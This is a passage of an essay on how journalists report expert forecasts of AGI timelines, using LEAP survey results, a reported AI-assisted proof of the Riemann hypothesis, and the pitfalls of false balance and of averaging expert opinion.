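Mathematics offers a much clearer case. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The next day, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

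The event happened before 2040, which is consistent with the experts' 60% forecast. But an expert who spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years would have given the event only about a 5% chance of happening before late November 2026. Most people would probably have put even less on the early years. This suggests the panel underestimated the speed of progress, though it is a single event.

Arguments against short timelines can go out of date quickly. In 2023 Kaiser could contrast AGI with a chatbot that often got tests right and numbers wrong. His advice to say which kind of AI one means is still good, but that example is now outdated. Morris's framework classes the expectation of AGI within a few years, when combined with optimism about the results, as "AI Hype". A reporter who uses the label that way has decided the question before looking at any evidence. Someone who calls a three-year forecast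 hype in December 2026 should be able to cite tests showing something that current models still fail at.

Proofs are a favourable case for AI because a computer can check every step and give the system immediate feedback. Nobody can check a business plan or a medical treatment this way. The Riemann proof therefore makes short timelines more plausible, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

Fast progress also doesn't excuse reporters who gave earlier dates than the forecasters did, because misquotation makes the record of predictions inaccurate. If archived articles misquote Goertzel as expecting superintelligence in 2027, people who later want to know which forecasters to trust will judge him on a prediction he never made.

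### One optimist and one sceptic

Hashim called the old climate coverage "both-sidesism", and many critics call it false balance. A reporter quotes one person from each side, and readers assume that opinion is evenly divided. This works well enough when opinion really is divided and both people are answering the same question. On the Millennium problem, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Quoting one expert from each group would have given readers a fair idea of the dispute.

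Quoting one researcher on each side of a question makes the minority look like half the field, even when the other side is much larger. In the AAAI survey, for example, 76% of respondents doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. But the share of experts who hold a view is also a limited guide to whether it is right, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and the minority may include the people who know most about the newest models.

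Pairing can also make two people seem further apart on dates than they are. Yann LeCun is the sceptic reporters most often set against Altman and Amodei, as AFP did in 2025. Yet Hashim wrote in late 2024 that LeCun expected AGI within a decade or two, or between about 2034 and 2044, which is earlier than LEAP's median of 2050. LeCun disagrees with the companies mainly about method, so a reader who takes him as the voice of long timelines will misjudge both his view and the views of experts who expect AGI later.

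Experts differ in more than how optimistic or sceptical they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was ruling out catastrophe, while another thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. A third objected that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". A reporter who quoted any two of them would present a debate between people talking about different things.

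An average also hides disagreement. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported LEAP's first results and usefully showed that company leaders were far from typical. But "the average expert" suggests a settled professional opinion. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

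Two opposing quotations can show that experts disagree but leave out how uncertain each one is, since people invited to represent a side tend to sound sure of it. A reporter could show this uncertainty by asking each expert for the dates by which they think AGI has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving. If an optimist answers 2027 and 2045 and a sceptic answers 2032 and 2090, their ranges overlap from 2032 to 2045, and they agree a good deal more than their quotations suggest.
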